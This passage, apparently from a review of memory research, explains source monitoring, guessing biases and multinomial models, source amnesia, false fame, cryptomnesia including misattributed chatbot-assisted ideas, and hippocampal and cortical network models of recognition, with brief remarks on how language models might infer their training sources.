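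Johnson and Raye proposed that perceiving and imagining tend to leave different records in memory. Someone who sees an apple on a table takes in its colour, its position and the time of day with little effort. Someone who imagines an apple has to call up the image and keep it in mind, and memory may retain traces of that work. Memories of imagined things should therefore contain more information about the person's own thinking and less about sights, places and times. People can use these differences to judge that a memory with plenty of sensory detail and few traces of thinking probably comes from something that happened.

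This account predicts that people should confuse imagined experiences with real ones more often when they imagine things in greater sensory detail. *Discriminating memories for actual and imagined taste experiences* tested this with fruit. Blindfolded people tasted four common fruits and imagined the taste of four others. Some concentrated on a few of each fruit's sensory qualities and others on many. A week later they saw twelve fruit names and judged whether they had tasted each fruit, imagined it or done neither. People who had concentrated on many qualities tended to say that they had tasted the fruits they had only imagined, though they were accurate about the fruits they had tasted. People who had concentrated on a few qualities were accurate about both the tasted and the imagined fruits.

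Henkel and colleagues found a similar confusion between the senses. People were more likely to falsely remember seeing an event if they had heard it and imagined seeing it than if they had only heard it. The effect was weaker if they had imagined both the sight and the sound. One explanation is that the real sound gave the memory perceptual detail, which made the imagined sight more convincing.

### Guessing the likely source

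When the details people remember do not show where a memory came from, they can still judge which source is more likely. A person who cannot remember whether a toothbrush was in the kitchen or the bathroom will tend to say the bathroom. This is often sensible, since toothbrushes are usually in bathrooms, but it makes source memory look better than it is.

Schaper and Bayen (2025), in *Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring*, used exactly this kind of material. In the control group of their first experiment, 60 students studied 64 household objects for four seconds each, with a label saying that the object was in the kitchen or in the bathroom. Half of the objects were in the room where one would expect them, like a frying pan in the kitchen, and half were in the other room. The students knew that they had to memorise the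 rooms. They then saw the 64 objects again, mixed with 32 new ones, and chose between "kitchen", "bathroom" and "not presented". Their answers were as follows:

| | Chose the expected room | Chose the unexpected room | Chose "not presented" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object shown in the expected room | 1,138 | 323 | 459 |
| Object shown in the unexpected room | 405 | 987 | 528 |
| New object | 137 | 70 | 1,713 |

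When students said that they had seen a studied object, they named the right room for 78% of the objects in expected rooms and 71% of those in unexpected rooms. This difference may come from guessing the expected room rather than from better memory. When students mistakenly thought they had seen a new object, they chose the expected room 66% of the time (last row), although the object had been in neither room and they had no source to remember.

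People do not always guess in this way. Sherman and Bessenoff (1999), in *Stereotypes as Source-Monitoring Cues*, found that people wrongly attributed stereotypical behaviour to a person more often than counter-stereotypical behaviour, but only when the true source was hard to determine and something had impaired recollection. People can also learn from the study list itself. *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?* distinguishes guesses based on general knowledge of the world from guesses that follow the proportions people have just observed. According to *Schema bias in source monitoring varies with encoding conditions*, general expectations should bias guesses only if people have not noticed these proportions, or if the proportions agree with the expectations. In one of its experiments, telling people in advance to remember the sources reduced the bias.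 Schaper and Bayen's students were told this too, and only half of the objects were in the room where one would expect them, but the students still favoured the expected room.

### Separating memory from guesswork

Researchers have long known that such biases can distort the results of source tests. *Response Strategies in Source Monitoring* gives examples from earlier studies and proposes a multinomial model to separate memory from bias. A multinomial model describes each answer as the end of a branching path, with a probability at every fork. The most important part is short. Once a person has recognised an item, she either remembers its source, with probability d, or has to guess. If a is the probability that a guess picks the true source, then

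chance of naming the right source = d + (1 − d)a

(This d is a probability, and has nothing to do with the sensitivity d′ of signal detection theory.)

Suppose people remember the source of only one in ten recognised items (d = 0.1) and otherwise guess the expected source 90% of the time. For items from the expected source, a is 0.9 and accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. For items from the unexpected source, a is 0.1 and accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A researcher who tested only items from the expected source would conclude that these people had excellent source memory.

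Very different people could produce the same score of 0.91:

| True source memory (d) | Chance of guessing the expected source | Accuracy, expected source | Accuracy, unexpected source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The first person remembers no sources and the last remembers most of them, but only their answers about items from the unexpected source distinguish them. A test can therefore measure source memory only if it includes such items. Even if a researcher knew that people guessed the expected source exactly 90% of the time, items from that source would be a poor way to detect a d of 0.1. Accuracy on those items would rise from 0.90 to 0.91, and the researcher would need about 3,600 answers for that difference to reach two standard errors. Accuracy on items from the unexpected source would rise from 0.10 to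 0.19, which would require only about 45 answers.

The formula also changes the interpretation of the kitchen and bathroom experiment. If students guessed the expected room 66% of the time, as they did for new objects, then their 78% accuracy for expected rooms implies a d of about 0.35. Their 71% accuracy for unexpected rooms implies a d of about 0.56, because guesses would have been right only 34% of the time. So the students seem to have remembered the unexpected rooms better, although their raw scores were lower.

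This rough calculation treats every "seen" answer as true recognition, but some of those answers were themselves guesses. The full model that Schaper and Bayen used allows for this. If D is the probability of recognising an object, b the probability of guessing that an unrecognised object is old, and g the probability of guessing the expected room, then for objects in expected rooms

chance of a right answer = D[d + (1 − d)g] + (1 − D)bg

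For unexpected rooms, 1 − g replaces g, and d can take a different value. Schaper and Bayen estimated g at 0.65, and d at 0.27 for expected rooms and 0.63 for unexpected ones. The 95% interval for d is much wider for expected rooms (0.05 to 0.51) than for unexpected ones (0.52 to 0.73), as one would expect if guesses hide most of the evidence about memory for expected sources. A second experiment gave similar estimates of d, 0.25 and 0.67.

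The difference probably arises because a frying pan in a bathroom attracts attention, so people think about it more. Studies with milder surprises have usually found no difference in source memory, and expectations there seem to affect only how people guess.

The multinomial model assumes that people either remember a source or do not, which is close to the threshold that critics of the 1994 dual-process model reject. Schaper and Bayen cite experiments that support the assumption, but if memory for source is graded, d is at best a summary of it. Tests need items from unexpected sources either way, because a person with graded memory can also use expectations when the memory is weak, and will then score well on items from the expected source.

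Schaper and Bayen also asked students, as they studied each object, how likely they were to remember its room. In the control group, 55 of the 60 students gave higher average ratings to objects in expected rooms, the opposite of the model's result. Another 60 students first heard a seven-minute explanation of this mistake and had to answer questions about it correctly before going on, but 40 of them still made it. Schaper and Bayen suggest that people cannot inspect their memories directly when they make such predictions, so they rely on beliefs about memory and on how easy the material feels. Expected pairs feel easier. People's opinions of their own source memory are therefore also inferences, and can be systematically wrong.

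The measurement problem is the same for a language model. A model asked where its training copy of a physics paper came from could guess "a collection of academic papers" and be right about nearly every physics paper without remembering the source of any. To distinguish memory from guessing, a researcher would need physics papers that reached the model by an unlikely route and whose text gives no hint of that route.

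### Why people remember who said what

The content of a statement can also affect memory for its source. Mirny and Spiller (2025), in *Source Memory Is More Accurate for Opinions than for Facts*, report 13 experiments with 7,510 participants in total. In a typical experiment, participants saw a series of invented people, each with a name, a photograph and four statements. Two statements were facts, such as that Aristotle was a Greek philosopher, and two were opinions, such as that chocolate ice cream tastes better than zucchini. After answering some questions about themselves, participants saw the statements again and picked the speaker of each from a panel of faces, half of them new.

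In the first experiment, people chose the right face for 46.8% of opinions and 34.3% of facts. Choosing at random among the 16 faces would give about 6%. In later experiments with flat rentals, book reviews and medical advice, people were again better at identifying the source of opinions, but by a much smaller margin, generally three to five percentage points. They did not consistently recognise opinions better than facts, so the advantage seems specific to remembering the source.

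Mirny and Spiller's explanation is that an opinion tells the listener something about the speaker, which strengthens the link between the two in memory. If so, facts about the speaker should have the same advantage, and they did. People identified the speaker for 42.2% of statements like "I play tennis every Monday", 41.1% of opinions and 38.2% of facts about the world. In another experiment, half of the participants learned that the people in the photographs were only repeating book reviews drawn from a hat. The advantage for opinions was then 1.0 percentage points, compared with 3.3 when the people pictured were supposed to have written the reviews. This fits the explanation, but the evidence for a real difference is weak (p = 0.092).

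Another reason for caution is that Mirny and Spiller measured the percentage of correct choices, which mixes source memory with guessing. Someone who remembers that one guest hated the flat might guess that the same guest called the curtains tasteless. Facts about the flat would give less basis for such a guess. The experiment with the hat does not rule this out, because people would also have less reason to expect a speaker's statements to fit together if the reviews were drawn at random. Some of the smaller effects also become uncertain once the analysis allows for differences between individual statements, the same kind of problem that Pratte and Rouder found in recognition experiments. With the flat rentals, the t statistic falls from 2.35 to 1.29, well short of the usual standard for significance.

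Three of the 13 experiments found no advantage for opinions. One used twelve long film reviews, and people remembered the sources of both kinds of statement poorly. Another showed people only the book's title when asking who had reviewed it. In the third, the sources were invented media outlets instead of people, and participants identified the outlet for 26.8% of opinions and 27.7% of news headlines. Mirny and Spiller did not expect these results and say they may be due to chance. But the result for media outlets fits their account, since an opinion from an unknown outlet may tell readers little about the outlet.

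## When knowledge survives and its source is lost

When people in Mirny and Spiller's experiments picked the wrong face, they could still know that one of the speakers had made the statement. People can also lose the source more completely, using a piece of information correctly without knowing that anyone ever gave it to them.

### Source amnesia

In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described a woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that can follow years of heavy drinking. She remembered almost nothing of recent events. When Claparède read her a story and questioned her a few minutes later, she could sometimes give details of it, but she denied that anyone had read it to her. She said it was just an idea that had passed through her mind by chance.

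*Retrieval without Recollection* (Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan, 1984) calls this source amnesia. The most precise of the later cases it describes comes from a 1981 study of a young man with a severe memory disorder after a head injury. An experimenter asked him about little-known facts, such as who holds the world record for shaking hands (Theodore Roosevelt), and then told him the answers. Twenty minutes later he could recall or recognise more than half of them. When he had retained a fact, the probability that he remembered its source was only 0.11. He usually said that he had guessed, or that he had read the fact in a newspaper or magazine. A healthy person matched to him remembered the source of every correct answer.

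A newspaper is a reasonable guess for the source of a piece of trivia, and it may sometimes have been correct, because the facts were real. A better test would use facts that nobody could have learned anywhere else.

Healthy people also forget sources, so the patients' problem was not obviously unusual. In an experiment from 1977, students saw photographs of faces in two different rooms. Two days later, they were right 96% of the time about which face they had seen, but only 58% of the time about which room they had seen it in, when guessing would give 50%. However, the students had to name one of the two rooms, so they could not say that they had never seen the face in either, even if they believed it. In the studies of patients, by contrast, only one experimenter was in the room, so a patient who got the source wrong could not name the wrong experimenter.

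Schacter and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. In source forgetting, a person knows that a fact came from the experiment but attributes it to the wrong experimenter. In source amnesia, the person recalls the fact but thinks it was a guess or came from outside the experiment.

### Invented facts from two experimenters

To make both errors possible, Schacter and colleagues had a man and a woman sit at opposite ends of a table, facing the patient, and take turns stating invented facts about famous people (Bob Hope's father was a fireman) and about people who did not exist (Alice Reznak is addicted to nicotine). They also asked ten easy lure questions, such as what Al Capone did. The right source for those answers was school, television or the newspapers, so patients could not assume that everything they knew came from the experimenters.

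The eight patients had conditions such as early Alzheimer's disease, encephalitis and head injury, and they forgot too quickly to be tested with an ordinary study list. An experimenter asked a question and gave the answer, and one of the experimenters asked it again after one or four other questions. If a patient guessed the answer the first time, the experimenter said it was wrong and supplied another, so that a later correct answer was unlikely to be a guess.

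For comparison, 24 students heard 54 invented facts and took a test after 20 minutes or a week. After a week they recalled about as many of the facts as the patients did:

| | Eight patients | Students after a week | Students after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts recalled | 30% | 31% | 55% |
| *Of the recalled facts:* | | | |
| Right experimenter | 37% | 58% | 85% |
| Wrong experimenter (source forgetting) | 24% | 36% | 12% |
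| Origin outside the experiment (source amnesia) | 39% | 6% | 3% |

All eight patients showed source amnesia for at least one fact, compared with five of the twelve students who waited a week. When people did attribute a fact to one of the experimenters, the patients chose the right one 61% of the time and the students 64%. The main difference was in whether they knew that either experimenter had told them the fact. (With only 46 such answers, the patients' 61% is not reliably better than guessing.)

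In 70% of the cases of source amnesia, the patients wrongly said that they had guessed the answer or worked it out. In the other 30%, they named a specific but false source. One patient correctly answered "cats" when asked what Henry Fonda was allergic to, and said she had learned it from a newspaper article, although the experimenters had invented this detail. On the lure questions, every patient gave the right answers and sensible sources.

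After a week's delay, the students' recall had fallen to the patients' level and their source forgetting had tripled, but source amnesia was still rare among them. This counts against the view that source amnesia is just a symptom of weak memory, with a single strength explaining both knowing a fact and remembering the occasion of learning it, since the two groups recalled the facts equally well but differed greatly in remembering the occasion. The comparison is imperfect because the patients' memories were seconds or minutes old and the students' were a week old. Schacter and colleagues accept that students might show as much source amnesia after months or years, just as few people remember who first told them that George Washington was the first US president. But they argue that students would have to forget many more of the facts first.

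The students may also have reasoned about the source. A student who recalls that Jane Fonda refuses to eat chicken can work out that she probably heard it from the two people who read her strange claims last week. Schacter and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding questions about invented facts that the students had never heard, but the students could still make the inference. This inference is an example of the deliberate route in the source monitoring framework, and some of the patients may have been unable to make it. The patients showed source amnesia for between 6% and 100% of the facts they recalled, and the rate was higher in those who did badly on two tests sensitive to frontal-lobe damage (a correlation of 0.74). The number of facts they recalled was not reliably related to their scores on those tests.

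Signs of frontal damage did not always come with source amnesia. Four other patients matched the first group on one of the frontal tests but did not have a severe memory disorder. They recalled only 17% of the facts after half an hour, yet never attributed a recalled fact to an outside source. The groups were very small, and Schacter and colleagues looked for the correlation only after seeing how much the patients varied. Still, it is plausible that damage to memory removes most of the details of the occasion and frontal damage makes it harder to use what is left.

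### Names that seem famous

A familiar name can mislead people even when they know nothing about the person. In 1989 Larry Jacoby and his colleagues had people read a list of unknown names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, and later judge which names in a longer list belonged to famous people. Soon after reading the first list, people could rule out Weisdorf because they remembered seeing his name there. A day later, they were more likely to call him famous than if they had never seen his name.

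In *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989) produced the same reversal by distracting people instead of using a delay. Students read names aloud from a screen, half of them while listening for runs of three odd numbers in a long string of digits. The famous names in the later test were moderately well known, like the architect Christopher Wren and the comedian Minnie Pearl. Most students could not have said what these people had done, so they had to rely on whether the name seemed familiar.

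In the first experiment, half of the names on the reading list were famous, so students could not tell whether a name was famous by remembering that it was on the list. Reading an unknown name raised the chance that students would call it famous from about 13% to 25%. Distraction during reading did not change this increase, although it badly damaged memory for the list. Students who had read with full attention recognised 65% of the names and falsely recognised 4% of new ones, compared with 43% and 13% for distracted students.

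The next two experiments set familiarity and recollection against each other. All the names on the reading list were now unknown, and the experimenters said so. Anyone who remembered reading a name could be certain that it was not famous. In the second experiment the distraction came during reading, and in the third it came during the fame test. The table gives the percentage of unknown names that students called famous:

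| | Names not read before | Names read earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention while reading | 31% | 19% |
| Distracted while reading | 17% | 27% |
| Full attention while judging fame | 18% | 13% |
| Distracted while judging fame | 14% | 28% |

Reading a name with full attention made students less likely to call it famous, because they often remembered it from the list, but reading it while distracted made them more likely to. The distracted students were also more cautious in general and accepted fewer of the truly famous names, so the comparison that matters is between the two columns.

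Jacoby and colleagues then estimated how familiar the names had become to students who did not remember reading them. Students who read with full attention later recognised 63% of the names, so the 19% they called famous must have come from the 37% they did not recognise. Dividing 0.19 by 0.37 gives 0.51, compared with 0.31 for new names. The same calculation for distracted students gives 0.39, compared with 0.19 for new names. Reading added 0.20 in both groups, so Jacoby and colleagues conclude that distraction affects recollection but not familiarity.

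Process dissociation uses this same calculation to find F, and the result is sensitive to the estimate of recollection. If students in the full-attention group had recognised only half of the names while judging fame, the gain would be 0.07 instead of 0.20. Jacoby and colleagues grant that recognition was probably lower during the fame test than in the recognition test, but argue that any error should be similar for both groups. A safer claim, which doesn't depend on this estimate, is that some names must have gained familiarity without the students recognising them, because distracted students called old names famous more often than new ones.

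The third experiment is the most surprising, because the students had read the names with full attention. They presumably had the information they needed to reject a name, but were too busy to retrieve it. The main results exclude eleven students who could not do both tasks. These students did poorly at the listening task and judged the names much as undistracted students did, perhaps because they could not stop checking whether they had seen each name before. Jacoby had the same trouble when he tried the tasks.

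The students' feeling of familiarity in these experiments was accurate in that they had encountered the names before. But the feeling didn't include the reason the names were familiar, and the question about fame suggested one. A reader who saw a paragraph in an email that morning could make the same mistake when asked whether it comes from a well-known book.

### Ideas that seem new

In 1976 a US court ruled that George Harrison's song "My Sweet Lord" infringed the copyright of "He's So Fine", an earlier hit by the Chiffons. The judge thought Harrison had copied the tune subconsciously. Psychologists call it cryptomnesia when someone produces something from memory but believes it is new or their own. It is hard to prove in real disputes because there is rarely a record of what the composer had in mind, whereas in an experiment the researcher knows who came up with each idea.

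Alan Brown and Dana Murphy introduced the standard test of unconscious plagiarism in 1989. Perfect and Stark (2012) describe its three stages in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*. People in a small group first take turns giving answers to a problem, or examples of a category such as fruit. Each person then tries to recall only their own answers. Finally, each tries to produce answers that nobody in the group has given. People can plagiarise in the second stage by recalling someone else's answer as their own, and in the third by offering an old answer as new.

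According to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018), people in Brown and Murphy's experiments claimed other people's ideas as their own in 3 to 9% of cases. The Marginalian (2014) quotes the psychologist Ronald Kellogg, who says of the same research that 75% of participants plagiarised at least once when recalling their own answers, and 70% when producing new ones. The two sets of figures are compatible because someone who gives many answers has many chances to make a mistake. Nearly all of the plagiarised answers came from other people, and participants rarely repeated their own earlier answers as new.

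Some of this plagiarism may be less interesting than it looks, because people who have to name fruit will often think of apples whether or not someone else has just said "apple". Brown and Murphy found more plagiarism than chance would produce, but Tenpenny, Keriazakos and colleagues (*In Search of Inadvertent Plagiarism*, 1998) found that this depended on the material. They had people read and produce real examples of some categories and made-up examples of others. People unwittingly repeated the real examples more often than chance would produce, but not the made-up ones. So hearing an answer may mainly make it easier to think of something one already knew, which would be quite different from unknowingly reproducing another composer's melody.

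A different objection is that Brown and Murphy's second stage required people to recall as many answers as they had originally given. Some may have filled the gaps with answers they suspected were someone else's. In later experiments, people could leave spaces blank, and they still claimed other people's answers.

How often people plagiarise also depends on the task. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia*, Marsh and Bower (1993) had people take turns with a computer "partner" to find words in letter puzzles. The participants then tried to recall the words they had found and to find new ones. They plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants, and the rate changed with the delay before the test and how thoroughly they had processed the words.

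### What makes another person's idea feel like one's own

Thinking of ways to improve someone else's idea can make it seem like one's own, but simply imagining the idea doesn't seem to have this effect. In Perfect and Stark's first experiment, students in groups of four suggested unusual uses for objects such as a brick or a shoe. They then imagined some of the ideas and wrote down three ways to improve each of some others. A week later, they tried to recall their own ideas. Of the 12 ideas from other people in each set, students claimed an average of 0.26 from the set they had not worked on and 0.50 from the set they had imagined, a difference too small to be reliable. They claimed about 1.4 from each set they had improved, so improving an idea raised the rate of plagiarism from roughly 2% to 11%.

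Perfect and Stark explain this through the source monitoring framework. Improving an idea leaves memories of one's own thinking, much as inventing it would, while imagining an idea mostly leaves memories of a picture. They also tested whether people adopt ideas they have improved because the improvements suit their own lives. Students improved some ideas for their own use and others for use by someone over 65, and plagiarised both equally often. This supports the explanation, since the work was similar in both cases and only its personal relevance changed.

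Improving the ideas did not make people more likely to offer them as new in the final stage. In the first experiment, students were more likely to offer an idea as new if they had not worked on it at all. More work on an idea can therefore help people know that it is old while also making them more likely to credit themselves with it.

Even irrelevant effort can have this effect. In Preston and Wegner's *The Eureka Error*, pairs of people took turns solving anagrams while exerting themselves at an unrelated task, such as squeezing a handgrip. They more often claimed their partner's solutions as their own if they had exerted themselves while working on the anagram and eased off as the solution appeared. They seem to have mistaken the physical effort for the effort of solving the anagram.

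In *Contexts of Cryptomnesia*, Macrae, Bodenhausen and Calvini (1999) varied the circumstances instead of the work. People plagiarised more from a partner of the same sex than from one of the opposite sex, and more if they recalled the ideas alone than with the partner present. Distraction also affected how often they plagiarised. The framework predicts the effects of similarity and distraction.

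*Social influences on unconscious plagiarism and anti-plagiarism* (2016) retested the two social effects. People again made more source errors after working with someone of the same sex, but this effect disappeared when they had to recall their own ideas and their partner's at the same time. The partner's presence affected only how willing people were to report ideas as correct answers, not which ideas came to mind.

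### Giving ideas away

Brown and Murphy's test can reveal people taking ideas but not giving them away, because it never requires anyone to recall a partner's ideas. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, added that task. Students worked in pairs, so that each produced half of the answers. They later tried to recall either their own answers or their partner's. The table gives the errors as a percentage of everything that students wrote down:

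| Delay | Partner's answers, when recalling one's own | Own answers, when recalling the partner's |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 6.5% | 17.4% |
| 1 day | 5.7% | 16.3% |
| 1 week | 13.4% | 30.6% |

The first row comes from an experiment in which students completed words from their first two letters, and the other rows come from an experiment in which they named members of categories. In both experiments, people credited their own answers to their partner more often than they claimed their partner's answers as their own.

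People remember their own answers better, so more of these can end up on the wrong list without any generosity toward the partner. Of the answers they recalled, people assigned about the same share of their own and their partner's to the wrong person (11% and 17% in the first experiment, not a reliable difference). They also tended to credit their partner with answers that neither had given. After a day, the lists of partners' answers contained 2.8 such answers on average, and the lists of people's own answers contained 0.75. People may reason that if they had thought of an answer themselves, they would remember doing so.

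These results make it hard to see cryptomnesia as self-serving theft. A self-serving bias should lead people to claim others' ideas more often than they credit others with their own, and there is no sign of that here. Public disputes can give a different impression because people complain when someone takes their idea, but seldom when someone gives them too much credit. Hollins and colleagues conclude that people are confused about sources in general, and Gingerich and Sullivan (2013), in *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas*, likewise consider source monitoring the most plausible explanation of cryptomnesia. Whether the person is to blame is a separate question. Harrison lost his case even though the judge did not think he had copied deliberately.

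Marsh and Bower proposed a simpler explanation, based on memory strength, that can account for much of this. In their model, a person's own answers are strongest on average, a partner's are weaker, and new ones are weakest. People call an answer old if its strength is above one criterion, and their own if it is also above a second, higher one. Donaldson explained "remember" and "know" answers in much the same way.

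Suppose the average strengths are 2.5, 1.5 and 0, in standard deviations, and the criteria are at 1 and 2.5. People would then credit their partner with 43% of their own answers but claim only 16% of their partner's as their own. They would also mistake 16% of new answers for old ones and attribute almost all of these to the partner. The model produces both patterns without any memory for source.

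In their last experiment, Hollins and colleagues tested the model by asking some people to recall their own answers and others to recall their partner's. Everyone wrote down whatever came to mind, with answers they thought were correct in one column and the rest in another. People thought of more of their own answers when those were the target (49 on average, against 41), and more of their partner's when those were (35 against 32). If each answer had a fixed strength, it should come to mind equally often in both tasks. So people can direct their search towards a source to some extent, as well as check answers once they have them.

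The experiment also showed how delay causes plagiarism. When people tried to recall their own answers after a day, they wrote down about 35 of their partner's, but put only 8% of these in the column for their own. After a week, they wrote down about 29 and put 29% of them in that column. People had become worse at rejecting their partner's answers, even though those answers did not come to mind more often.

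### Misremembering work done with a chatbot

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with a chatbot as the partner in *The AI Memory Gap*. They asked 184 people to suggest five solutions to each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean. Participants gave each idea in a few keywords, then wrote a sentence explaining it. They did half of each task alone and half with a chatbot, whose text they had to copy instead of typing their own. About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with the chatbot's help, and then whether they had written the sentence alone or with its help. Fewer than 10% had expected a memory test.

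| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92% | 92% |
| With chatbot | Alone | 38% | 79% |
| Alone | With chatbot | 64% | 80% |
| With chatbot | With chatbot | 79% | 89% |

The 38% is well below the 50% expected from random guessing. When people had written the sentence themselves, they claimed most of the chatbot's ideas as their own. This resembles what happened when Perfect and Stark's students improved other people's ideas. The explanation may be the same, since writing about an idea also leaves memories of one's own thinking.

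Guesswork could also produce this pattern. The test showed people the sentence but not the original keywords, and 58% of them said they had used writing style as a clue. Someone who decides that a sentence sounds like her own may assume that the idea was hers too. She will be right whenever she did both steps alone, even if she remembers nothing about the idea. The kitchen and bathroom experiment had the same problem with expected and unexpected sources, and here mixed work is the unexpected case.

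The formula from that experiment gives a rough estimate of how often people remembered the source of an idea. Suppose they remember it with probability d, whatever the source, and otherwise guess in a way that depends on who wrote the sentence. For sentences that people wrote alone, the two accuracies, 0.92 and 0.38, add up to 1 + d, so d is about 0.30, and people who did not remember the source would have guessed "my own idea" almost 90% of the time. For the chatbot's sentences, d is about 0.43. Zindulka and colleagues fitted a fuller multinomial model and estimated that people remembered the source of 39% of the ideas they recognised and 62% of the sentences. But their model assumes a single guessing rate for all ideas, and they report that it does not capture the link between the two answers. By either estimate, people remembered the source of their ideas far less often than the 92% in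 the first row suggests.

People had little sense of this. Their confidence about the chatbot ideas they had written up themselves averaged 80 out of 100 and was barely higher when they were right than when they were wrong. Overall, they overestimated their accuracy by about 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

Zindulka and colleagues attribute the errors to the use of AI, but they did not include a group that worked with another person. People also confuse their own ideas with those of human partners, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether a chatbot makes the problem worse than a human partner would. Copying a chatbot's answer also takes less thought than inventing one, which may be why people were less likely to recognise work they had done entirely with the chatbot (88%, against 98% for work done alone).

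### Where the three failures differ

In source amnesia, false fame and cryptomnesia, a past event affects what people say, but they do not identify the event correctly. In source amnesia, people recall the fact but little or nothing of the occasion when they learned it, whereas in false fame they mistake the cause of a feeling of familiarity. The students distracted during the fame test had probably kept enough information to avoid this mistake.

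Cryptomnesia covers two mistakes. Someone who recalls a partner's answer as their own knows it is old and is wrong only about whose it was. Someone who offers an old answer as new either does not find it familiar or ignores the familiarity. Hollins and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment that supports this distinction by measuring how quickly people could tell that a string of letters was a word. People were faster with words they later plagiarised than with words they did not. Among the plagiarised words, they were faster with those they later recalled as their own than with those they offered as new. So a word can be active enough in memory to come to mind without seeming old.

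The remedies differ too. Paying attention prevents false fame if the person can still recollect the list. Having to consider both possible sources can reduce errors about whose idea something was. Neither would help much if the person retains no information about the occasion. They can then only infer a likely origin, like the young man who said he had read it in a newspaper.

If language models have no recollection of training, they are in his position with every text they learned from. But inferring the source would work better for a model than it did for him, because almost everything a model knows that isn't in its context window came from its training data. "I learned that in training" will therefore usually be true, whether or not the model remembers learning it.

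## Neural networks that recognise but cannot recall

Patients with amnesia can lose most of their recollection and still find things familiar, but it is hard to know exactly what a damaged brain has kept. With an artificial neural network, the researcher decides how the units connect and learn, and can inspect every weight afterwards. Psychologists and neuroscientists used such networks to study recognition well before chatbots existed, and some of the networks could tell old items from new ones without being able to reproduce any of them.

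### Slow learning and fast learning

The theory behind several of these networks grew out of research on amnesia. In 1957 William Scoville and Brenda Milner described H.M., a man who had lost much of the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of his brain in an operation. He had great difficulty remembering anything that happened after the operation or in the weeks and months before it, but his older memories seemed intact. In some other severe cases, the memory loss reaches back 15 years or more. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) asked why memories depend on the hippocampus at first but not later.

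Experiments on rats suggest that the memories do change. In two studies, rats performed at chance if the damage came within a day of an experience, and much better if it came later. If memories only faded with time, older ones should not have survived the damage better than recent ones. McClelland and colleagues propose that the hippocampus stores an event quickly and then repeatedly reinstates it in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, and that each repetition changes the connections there a little.

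This arrangement makes sense if one network cannot easily do both jobs. Suppose a network has learned about many birds and represents similar birds by similar patterns of activity. Robins and sparrows share many connections, so whatever it learns about one carries over to the other. But if it then trains only on penguins, the shared connections change to suit penguins, and its answers about robins get worse. Learning slowly and mixing penguins with other birds avoids this, because the connections come to reflect what the examples have in common. But an event happens only once, so storing it requires large, immediate changes, which are safe only if the event uses units that few other memories use.

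The neocortex learns regularities slowly, using overlapping representations, while the hippocampus learns events quickly, using separate ones. Patients with hippocampal damage fit this division. After studying items that follow the rules of an artificial grammar, they remember the items poorly but can judge as well as healthy people whether new items follow the same rules.

### A network with a familiarity score

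In *Modeling Hippocampal and Neocortical Contributions to Recognition Memory* (2003), Norman and O'Reilly applied this theory to recognition by building one network for each system.

The cortical network has two layers. The input layer represents an item by 24 features, such as its colour or shape, each with ten possible values. It feeds a second layer of 1,920 units, which represents the cortex around the hippocampus. These units inhibit one another, so only about 192 are strongly active at any time. Their connections start at random strengths, so any new item matches some units slightly better than others.

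The network learns by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens the connection between two units that are active together. The units that respond best to an item form stronger connections with its features, so they respond more strongly the next time it appears and inhibit their competitors more. A new item weakly activates many units, but as it becomes familiar, it activates fewer units more strongly. Norman and O'Reilly measured an item's familiarity as the average activity of the 192 most active units, and this average rises with every exposure.

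The number measures how well an item matches what the network has studied, but does not identify which studied item it matches. The network also cannot fill in the missing half of an item. Norman and O'Reilly attribute this to slow learning and to the overlap between representations. A simpler reason is that the connections run only from the input to the second layer, so the network cannot reproduce a stored pattern at the input. The absence of recall is therefore partly a design choice, and the more informative result is how well the network recognises items without it.

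### A network that restores the whole pattern

The hippocampal network receives the same 24 features but passes them to a region in which very few units respond to any one item, so different items activate mostly different units. If 10% of the units are active at a time, two unrelated items will share about 10% of their active units by chance; if 2% are active, they will share only about 2%. During study, the network links the active units to one another and, through a further region, to a copy of the item's features on an output layer. At test, the network can retrieve a whole item from part of it, a process called pattern completion. The part activates some of the item's units, these activate the rest through their links, and the complete item appears on the output layer.

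Norman and O'Reilly turned recall into a recognition judgment by counting the recalled features that matched the test item, subtracting those that did not, and dividing by 24. An item with 18 matches and 2 mismatches would score 0.67. They called an item old if it scored at least 0.40.

In the standard simulation, each network studied 20 items and then had to distinguish 10 of them from 10 lures. Familiarity scores formed two overlapping bell curves, as signal detection theory assumes. Most lures had recall scores of zero and none reached 0.2, while studied items tended to score either zero or well above it. This is close to Yonelinas's 1994 dual-process model, in which recollection either fails or gives near-certain evidence. Yonelinas assumed that pattern, but in the simulation it results from how the network is connected.

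The pattern of recall also depends on how similar the items are. When Norman and O'Reilly doubled the average overlap between items, from 20% to 40.5%, the hippocampal network could no longer keep them apart. It recalled features that most items shared, even in response to lures, and the recall scores also formed overlapping bell curves. So the same network can produce either the all-or-none recollection of the 1994 model or the graded recollection that critics prefer. The graded result resembles that of the experiment with 200 similar suburban houses, where the usual threshold seemed to disappear.

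Restoring a pattern counts as recollection only if the pattern includes something about the occasion on which it was studied. Norman and O'Reilly mention a direct test of this, in which the network studies items with context labels and then has to restore the labels from the items alone, but they used the simpler score.

### Rejecting a lure by remembering something else

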